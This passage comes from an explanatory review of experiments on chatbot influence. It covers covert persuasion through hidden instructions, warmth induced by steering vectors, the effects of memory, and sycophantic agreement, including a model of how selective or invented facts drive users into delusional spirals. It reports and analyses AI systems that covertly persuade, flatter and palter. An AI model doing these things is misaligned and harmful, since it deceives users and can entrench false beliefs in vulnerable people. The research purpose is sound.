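Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. Outside them, both steps limit the result:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Few participants received the message often. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks, but most of these gave no opportunity to bring it up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Abortion, perhaps a more obvious topic for political persuasion, came up in 0.04%.

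After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered a mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. These changes raised the share to 60% by the end of the experiment. Without them, reaching 60% would have taken another eleven weeks.

Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of meeting at least one real argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by this share gives an estimate for the people the arguments reached:

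0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

Velez and colleagues used unrounded figures and report 0.068 SD. The calculation assumes that the secret instructions did not affect people who never encountered an argument. Even among people who did encounter one, the effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the rarity of these encounters explains only part of the difference.

The message was also weak when it arrived. People assigned to hear arguments for basic income had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those assigned to hear arguments against it had 1.8. In a typical one of these conversations, the sentences naming the policy came to 54 words. Over eight weeks, that makes roughly:

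3.0 × 54 ≈ 160 words for people hearing arguments in favor

1.8 × 54 ≈ 100 words for people hearing arguments against

The corresponding sentences in the single open conversation totaled 212 words, so two months of regular contact contained less persuasion than that one conversation.

More exposure did not lead to a larger effect. Velez and colleagues replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. The researchers suggest that a passing remark in a conversation about something else is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument full of information.

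The two groups also differed by only about one brief remark. If every persuasive conversation had added the same small amount, the group with more openings would have moved only about 0.03 SD further, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence against a dose effect, and no evidence about what hundreds of conversations on one subject would do.

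Fading may also have kept the effect from growing. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD when the researchers widened the window to seven days. People were not randomly assigned to have recent openings, but the pattern is consistent with each remark wearing off within days.

A company could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, at some risk of discovery. Participants in the covert group already rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not use it measurably less during the experiment.

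In most crisis cases, the chatbot doesn't have to wait for an opening, because a user preoccupied with a theory or with thoughts of suicide raises the subject again and again. The covert experiment shows how hard it is for a chatbot to push an unrelated idea on someone, so it is a poor guide to cases where the user supplies the idea.

### Four weekly conversations about one subject

If the covert arguments failed because they were brief and rare, people should change more when they discuss the same subject at length every week. An Italian project, described in *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing this. Each of 770 adults had one conversation a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, keeping the same subject and the same randomly assigned model throughout.

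Participants began by stating their position in at least 50 words. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in participants' arguments and never let them change the subject. Each conversation lasted ten exchanges. The screen showed ready-made challenges participants could put to the model, such as asking whether it was sure.

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had participants rate after every session, from 1 to 100, how convinced they were of their initial arguments. These ratings were mostly stable. People who were highly convinced after one session rarely became much less convinced later. Ratings on this and the study's other scales typically moved by about 10 points from one week to the next.

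This stability is limited evidence because the first rating came after the first conversation and would already include any change that conversation caused. The study also had no comparison group that talked about something else or did not use a chatbot. At most, the ratings suggest that the second, third and fourth conversations added little to any effect of the first. Selection may also have affected the results, because only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything and passed the quality checks.

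People who trusted AI more also said that the conversations had changed their opinions more. The paper's title overstates this as evidence that only susceptible people can be persuaded. The opinions of more trusting people may have changed more, or these people may have been more willing to credit the chatbot with changing them. Carrillo and colleagues interpret the answers as showing that people felt influenced, not as a direct measure of changed belief.

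### Four weeks with a warm or a distant chatbot

None of these experiments varied how the chatbot related to its user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by changing the model's internal numbers. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one formal in each pair, to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers makes the model more relationship-seeking, while subtracting it makes the model colder and more impersonal.

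Changing the number that multiplies the vector makes the model more or less relationship-seeking. The researchers used five settings, from −1 (most distant) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Written instructions such as "be friendly" could also set the style, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In simulated conversations where a user asked the model to change its style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model barely changed.

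In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A computer assigned each person a setting, a type of topic (either personal and emotional matters or British policy) and a model with or without memory. Another 1,506 people had one session and returned for a survey a month later.

At first, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than distant ones on a hundred-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired a little of the relationship-seeking versions and liked the distant ones more than they had at first.

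Signs of attachment followed a different course. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations for the week had ended. Those with relationship-seeking versions rated their sadness 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. People's sense that the chatbot understood them declined over the same period. Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on addiction, where people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

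The comparison is suggestive, but the rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Some of it may have been a response to the study ending rather than to a bond that had grown over the month. The extra rise for relationship-seeking versions was also barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness about endings rose or fell. About 23% became sadder while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. This percentage means little by itself, because sorting people by two noisy trends will put some of them in every category. The difference between randomized groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant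 one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional rather than political.

Engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5 and were lower at the strongest setting, +1, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to about +0.28, not far below the peak. A company that chose its chatbot's manner by asking users what they liked could therefore unintentionally end up near the setting that produces the most attachment.

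### Whether a month has effects that one session does not

One way to look for an effect of exposure is to compare the month-long trial with the single-session group. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people did not enter them at random. The chatbot's setting was random within each group, so researchers can estimate the effect of relationship-seeking behavior separately after one session and after a month of sessions.

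After the month, people who had talked with relationship-seeking versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had talked with distant versions. In the single-session group, the difference was 1.3 points, which chance could explain. Relationship-seeking versions also raised belief that AI systems are conscious and have feelings by 4.9 points after a month of use, but had no detectable effect on this belief in the single-session group.

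This is the clearest evidence in any of these trials that repeated exposure can change a belief about the world. It is relevant to crisis cases because many of the chatbots in the Stanford logs claimed or implied that they were sentient. But the two groups also differed in timing. The month-long group answered at the end of its final session, while the single-session group answered about a month after its only conversation, so any effect of that conversation might have faded before anyone measured it. Most participants in both groups still did not believe that AI is conscious.

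The attachment did not come with better or worse mental health. Relationship-seeking versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but after four weeks their effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). They also had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection. People assigned to emotional conversations ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people assigned to political ones.

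In tests of the model, strengthening the steering vector made it more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% across a wider range of settings than the trial used. Participants with the warmer versions may therefore have responded partly to being agreed with, and this trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

It also cannot show whether affection makes people talk longer, as the Stanford logs suggested it might, because the researchers fixed the length of each session. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that left participants freer to keep talking. The researchers randomly assigned some people to a voice version of ChatGPT designed to be emotionally engaging and others to a neutral voice. People with the engaging voice talked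 for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for those with the neutral one. A more expressive manner may lengthen conversations, but the difference in this trial was only about half a minute a day.

### What memory adds

A user profile added little in single conversations, but a memory that builds up over weeks might add more. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, half the participants used a version of the AI that received written summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their feelings and the advice it had given. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, these participants answered 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 33 among those whose version had no memory.

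Memory nevertheless had little effect on most outcomes. It did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, or change participants' emotional or social health. It did shift people's view of the chatbot slightly from tool toward friend, by 3 points, and made AI seem more conscious to them, by 4.5 points. Relationship-seeking behavior had much larger effects on both, at 14 and 11 points.

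A warm manner may make a chatbot seem more personalized, partly making up for a lack of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those given a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalized than those given a distant version. Users' sense of being known is therefore an unreliable sign of how much information the system has about them.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial focused on personalization. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships with other people, including how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality, and a control group's received neither.

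Over the five days, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. They also reported deeper conversations and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness grew at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot had information about the person, and neither kind of personalization detectably changed average closeness.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalization. Their evidence about personalization is stronger, because they randomly assigned people to different kinds of it. Everyone had five sessions, so there was no randomized group with fewer. The rise in closeness could come from repeated exposure or from later topics that invited more intimate conversations.

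There were some exceptions. The researchers counted the personal details in people's messages and found that the number rose each day in every group, but faster when the chatbot had memory. The participants' own ratings did not show this difference, so people may tell a chatbot with memory more without realizing it. Both personalized versions also made people less willing to take the chatbot's advice in the first session. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions on how to personalize probably caused the difference.

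Closeness grew over the five days of the DeepMind trial, while feelings of being understood declined in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. The difference may be due to timing, because Kirk and colleagues took their first measurement at the end of the first week, about when the DeepMind trial finished. People may warm to a chatbot for several days and then lose interest. This explanation is a guess, since the trials also used different models and the DeepMind participants discussed only personal relationships.

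These results make memory a less likely explanation for the crisis cases, but they come from tests of a mild form of it. The summaries covered at most four weeks of short conversations, on topics the researchers chose or listed. Most participants probably had no private theory or secret plan for the chatbot to bring up again. A chatbot that remembers a delusion and treats it as fact might have effects that do not appear when it remembers someone's job or a quarrel with a friend.

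### Heavy use and loneliness

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. A computer assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The paper reports two kinds of results, which are easy to confuse because both concern loneliness and dependence.

The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. People using either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people using text, with differences of about 0.1 points or less on scales of four or five points. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those with open-ended conversations. The researchers compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, but the assigned version affected how long people used it,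 so this adjustment weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

The two trials used different comparison groups, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. In the British trial, emotional conversations increased reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points compared with debating government policy. In the other trial, people assigned personal topics showed lower dependence than people who could talk about anything, including their personal lives.

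In the better-known results, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socializing less with other people. These associations remained after the researchers accounted for how lonely, sociable or dependent each person had been at the start. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to heavy use, so self-selection could still explain the associations. For example, a breakup in the second week might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk with the chatbot more, and the starting measurements would not have captured that.

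Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month. The study had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to using one. The associations with heavy use do show that the people who use chatbots most differ from typical users, even in a paid study where almost everyone talked for only a few minutes a day.

### Contact time compared with a crisis case

A trial's length in weeks can be a misleading guide to how much conversation it contained, so the table shows the total for each participant. Two studies did not report minutes, so their totals are estimates based on the British political conversations, which averaged seven exchanges in nine minutes.

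| Study | Schedule | Total contact per person |
|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One conversation | 9 minutes |
| Carrillo and colleagues | 4 sessions of 10 exchanges | About 50 minutes (estimate) |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 sessions of 15–20 minutes | 1.3–1.7 hours |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 sessions of 5–10 minutes | 1.7–3.3 hours |
| Fang and colleagues | Daily use for 28 days | 2.5 hours on average; 13 hours for the heaviest user |
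| Velez and colleagues | About 65 conversations in 8 weeks | About 7 hours (estimate), including 100–160 words about basic income |

The estimate for the last study also assumes that users kept sending about five messages per conversation, as they did before the covert arguments began.

News reports in 2025 put Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT at about 300 hours over three weeks. That would average 14 hours a day, so the figure may include pauses between messages. Even half that total would be 60 times the average participant's total in the MIT and OpenAI trial and more than ten times the heaviest user's. At the pace of the British conversations, the longest of the Stanford logs would have taken about 1,300 hours.

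The trials are still long enough to rule out some effects. A few hours with a warm chatbot, spread over a month, do not noticeably damage the average adult's mental health. The confidence interval in the British trial excludes an average effect larger than 0.05 SD in either direction. Memory of earlier conversations does not quickly create a much stronger bond. A chatbot that occasionally makes political remarks in ordinary conversations has little effect on its users' opinions, at least if it is as restrained as the one Velez and colleagues tested.

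A trial with 2,000 participants would probably miss rare reactions. Participants in the British trial could press a button to report harm, and they used it only for technical problems. But someone enthusiastic about a delusion would have no reason to press it.

All of these trials also kept conversations short, restricted the subject or did both. None assigned people to spend several hours a day discussing a belief that mattered to them with a chatbot that kept agreeing. The participants were adults, whereas Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Mathias Habib were between 14 and 16.

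Extrapolating from the short trials cannot fill this gap. In the British trial, enjoyment of the warm chatbot fell over time while sadness about endings rose. If enjoyment kept falling, most people would lose interest long before they reached 300 hours. If sadness about endings kept rising in a few of them, those few would make up a growing share of the people still talking to the chatbot.

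## Experiments on chatbots that agree with the user

Most persuasion experiments test arguments against a person's view, but in many crisis cases the chatbot affirmed what the user already believed or planned. Since 2025, researchers have also run randomized experiments with chatbots that agree with people about politics, quarrels and personal decisions.

### Why agreement may meet less resistance

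People who hear arguments against their view have reasons to resist them. They may already know some counterarguments or suspect the other side's motives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people rejected advice that conflicted with their prior opinions. People who are told they were right all along don't have these reasons to look for flaws.

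A confident believer has little room to rise on an attitude scale, but a small increase near the top can mean a lot. Going from 90% to 99% confidence raises the person's odds that the belief is true from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, an elevenfold increase. Evidence that strong would take a person who started at 50% to about 92%, so a before-and-after score would show a change of 42 points instead of 9.

A rating of agreement can also miss how certain or committed people are. Two people may both choose "strongly agree" even though only one would reconsider if a friend objected. In the petition experiments, a conversation led many existing supporters to sign but barely changed average support. Researchers therefore need to ask separately how sure people are and what they intend to do.

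Outside a paid experiment, people can also resist a disagreeable chatbot by leaving or switching to a more pleasant one. An agreeable chatbot's advantage may therefore come more from how many conversations people have with it than from how much each one changes their views.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people that measured certainty as well as opinion. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate one group's view of gun control and to question another's, and it had no special instructions for a third group. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The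 second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and people more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. People who talked with agreeable chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts that supported the participant's view, while others only validated it. The one-sided facts mainly accounted for the increases in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly accounted for participants' enjoyment. This fits the British finding that information persuades better than psychological technique. It also suggests that praise alone, which was common in the logs of users who reported delusions, may strengthen a belief less than new "evidence" for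 it does. Praise could still keep people in the conversation long enough to receive more of that evidence.

Participants viewed the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and preferred talking with the agreeable ones. People are therefore most suspicious of the chatbots that could correct them.

### Quarrels with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's agreement affects people's judgment of their own conflicts. For most people, this judgment can have more immediate consequences than a more extreme opinion about gun control, because refusing to apologize can end a friendship.

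The researchers first checked how often chatbots side with users. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, the community had judged that the poster was in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The tests date from 2025, and some newer models may behave differently.

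Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior.

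| Experiment | Participants | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

For real conflicts, people who received agreement from the chatbot gave an average rating of about 5.2 for being in the right, while those who received criticism gave about 4.2. Agreement reduced willingness to repair the relationship by about 10% compared with criticism.

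The participants with imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. Writing to an imaginary person has no real consequences, but it is closer to actual behavior than giving a rating.

A warm, human-like style did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labeling the reply as human or AI did not change the effect of agreement either, although people trusted replies labeled as human more. The reply's content mattered more than its tone or apparent source, at least in a single exchange. Agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's perspective, which may be one reason they made people less willing to apologize.

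These experiments exaggerate the effect of agreement because they had no neutral chatbot. In the live conversations, one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, earlier version of the article). The one-point gap in people's ratings therefore combines the effects of being supported and being condemned. If the critical chatbot lowered ratings by half a point, agreement raised them by only half a point. The researchers found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as support, which makes a neutral chatbot hard to build.

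Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that gave them. They called the agreeable and critical chatbots objective at about the same rate. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but do not realize the flattery is making them more self-centered and "more morally dogmatic."

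### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot and had people use the chatbots for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

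The researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a second model remove any validating language from the chatbot's replies. Comparing this chatbot with the agreeable one isolates the effect of active agreement better than comparing agreement with condemnation does.

People who used the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD). They did not spend less time with other people. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD).

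In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make participants blame the person they had quarreled with more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. This casts doubt on one possible explanation, that the agreeable chatbot made people think worse of the other person. It also suggests that the critical chatbot produced part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two experiments used different measures.

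Another explanation, from Ibrahim and colleagues, is that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the agreeable group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. But the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot, not the feeling of being understood, so something else that changed with that feeling could explain the link.

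People who used the agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks, and they showed no significant loss of intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong.

Participants whose chatbot agreed with them reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people in either of the other chatbot groups. Agreement may therefore affect what people plan to do without making them measurably surer that they are right, a change that a belief scale would not detect.

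The trial is a weak test of whether repeated agreement entrenches a belief. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, and participants chose a topic for each session, so most probably did not spend three weeks on one idea. The effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. That counts against the idea that agreement harms only an easily identified group, but the researchers did not test whether the effects differed for people with a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

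In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with unlabeled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. The agreeable chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In ordinary use, many people would therefore choose the agreeable version, and a company that followed their choices would give them more of it.

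### Acting on a chatbot's advice

Luettgau and colleagues studied whether people follow chatbots' advice. They had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

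Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Discussing a problem therefore raised the share who reported following advice by about 16 percentage points. The hobby group's rate may be high because the suggestions were easy to follow, such as trying a new recipe, or because participants said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

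People did not seem more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed advice that an automated rater judged to be high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the reported rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, another small effect of personalization.

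The chatbots in this experiment were not designed to be sycophantic, and an overall measure of sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the advice. In a later exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often after conversations that contained more flattery. The researchers did not randomize flattery, and people who were already eager for advice may have led the chatbot to flatter them more.

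Following the advice did not make people measurably better off than talking about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being (−0.09 points, 95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points and could easily have been due to chance. People who said they had followed the chatbot's advice improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

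Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals whose mental health had worsened. In each group, about 6% to 8% of participants crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or got noticeably worse, regardless of what they had discussed. Someone who collected only the stories of participants who deteriorated after talking with the chatbot would have found more than a hundred. Judging by the control group, a similar share would probably have deteriorated after a chat about hobbies.

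The experiment was safer than ordinary use because an automated filter checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. The result is therefore little evidence of what people do with dangerous advice.

Two other findings count against the idea that people simply do what a chatbot suggests. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with an AI and others with a person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much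 they gave.

The AI that talked with people about Save the Children did raise donations, but it was set up to do that. The AI in the £97 experiment had instructions only to discuss the decision and stay on topic. People may enjoy a chatbot's advice, and report following it, mainly when it supports what they already planned to do.

### How agreeable evidence can create near certainty

The experiments show small to moderate average effects, mostly after one conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what could happen over a hundred rounds on a single question. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If even such a person can spiral, delusional spiraling does not require careless reasoning.

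In the model, a claim about the world is either true or false, and the user starts out 50% confident in it. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, choosing a side at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% confident in the claim supports it in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot privately finds two facts that bear on the claim. Each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
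3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π (the Greek letter pi), it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, inventing a result if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot always picks facts at random and reports them honestly.

Only the user's last assumption is wrong. The chatbot has no goal of convincing the user of a particular view, and it supports whichever side the user voiced.

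The update uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a fact of this kind if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here it is (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, so each agreeable fact is weak evidence for the claim.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his employer is secretly monitoring his phone, and that this is false. His starting odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 1 to 9. He keeps raising the suspicion, and each time the chatbot gives him one fact in its favor. After n such facts, his odds are:

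(1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

| Agreeable facts | Odds that the suspicion is true | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 86% |
| 15 | 49 | 98% |
| 17 | 109 | 99% |

No single fact raises an ideal Bayesian's confidence in the suspicion by more than about ten percentage points, but seventeen of them make him nearly certain. Seven would be enough if each were three times as likely when the suspicion is true as when it is false. One participant in the conspiracy experiments went from 49% to 99% confidence in a single conversation. An ideal Bayesian would need eleven or twelve of the weaker facts to move that far.

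The chatbot does not even have to lie. Suppose it can report only real facts but may choose between the two it finds. Because the suspicion is false, each fact has a 3 in 5 chance of counting against it. The chance that at least one of the two supports it is:

1 − (3/5 × 3/5) = 0.64

In 100 rounds, the man would hear about 64 facts for his suspicion and 36 against it, a net gain of 28. He would therefore need about 60 rounds to reach the net gain of 17 that takes him to 99%. An honest chatbot choosing facts at random would give him about 40 for and 60 against, which would move him toward the truth. The agreeable chatbot would be paltering, or misleading him with true statements, as GPT-4o did in the conspiracy experiments.

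### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99% confident in the false side. Spirals almost never happened with an honest chatbot. They happened in about half the conversations with a chatbot that always sought to agree, because users began at 50% confidence and could become convinced of either side. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply in ten produced significantly more spirals than an honest one. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

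Researchers compared a sycophantic chatbot, which invented facts that supported the user's opinion, with one that invented facts at random. Both misled some users, but the sycophantic chatbot misled more, because each of its replies made the user more likely to voice the same opinion again.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. Warning users also helped. The researchers simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. These users spiraled much less, and they were safest with extremely sycophantic chatbots, because constant agreement was easy to detect. Moderate sycophancy was harder to detect and still caused some spirals. A chatbot that selected true facts misled informed users more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

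This may help explain why suspicion does not always protect people. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks suspected his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe.

The model shows that a spiral is possible without irrational reasoning, but not how often spirals happen. The researchers chose plausible values for the starting belief, the strength of the facts and the number of rounds, rather than estimating them from real conversations. The simulated users also have no friends, newspapers or other sources of information, and cannot close the chat. A single friend who answered each of the chatbot's facts with an equally strong opposing fact would cancel its influence.

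The example of the suspicious employee adds an assumption of its own, that he keeps raising his suspicion. In the full model, a person with a 10% belief would voice it in only one round in ten and would otherwise express the opposite view, which the chatbot would then support. The chance that he would voice the suspicion in each of the first five rounds is the product of his belief before each one:

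0.10 × 0.14 × 0.20 × 0.27 × 0.36 ≈ 0.0003

The same sycophantic chatbot would therefore talk most people out of a faint suspicion. A frightened or fascinated person, however, may keep asking about the unlikely possibility and never mention the likely one. This would make preoccupation a major risk factor. It would also combine two explanations for the crisis cases that might seem to compete, because the chatbot's agreement would strengthen the belief, but only in people who keep returning to it.

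### Feedback between the user and the chatbot

In the model, the chatbot is as sycophantic in the last round as in the first. In *Technological folie à deux*, however, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that both the user and the chatbot change. Folie à deux, French for "madness of two," is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The researchers call the equivalent process between a user and a chatbot "bidirectional belief amplification."

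A user might begin by mentioning a vague fear. The chatbot tends to agree and adapts to what the user has written, so it restates the fear more confidently. The user takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and writes the next message with more conviction. The chatbot adapts to that message too, and its next reply goes further. Dohnány and colleagues use the chatbot's "belief" only as shorthand for the role it plays and don't claim that it believes anything.

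The hypothesis also explains why the same chatbot might affect users differently. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) lists the conditions that the loop is thought to need in the user, including psychological vulnerability, biased reasoning and social isolation. A person with a secure hold on reality and friends who disagree with them would interrupt the loop early. This fits clinicians' reports that chatbots mostly amplified symptoms people already had.

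*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with folie à deux, in which a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to a close companion who is not psychotic. A chatbot has no illness to pass on, and the user may not simply be a healthy person who has absorbed someone else's strange idea. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* also notes that nobody knows the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases. This is a good reason to avoid the psychiatric term, but a feedback loop could exist whatever doctors call the result.

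The evidence for the chatbot's half of the loop is better than the evidence for the user's. When Stanford researchers replayed conversations to newer models, longer histories made delusional replies more common, even though the users' messages stayed fixed. On the user's side, the experiments show that a chatbot's agreement can make healthy adults more certain of a political opinion and less willing to apologize. No one has randomly assigned people with emerging delusions, for whom the loop would matter most, to an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

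## How rare the severe cases are and who is affected

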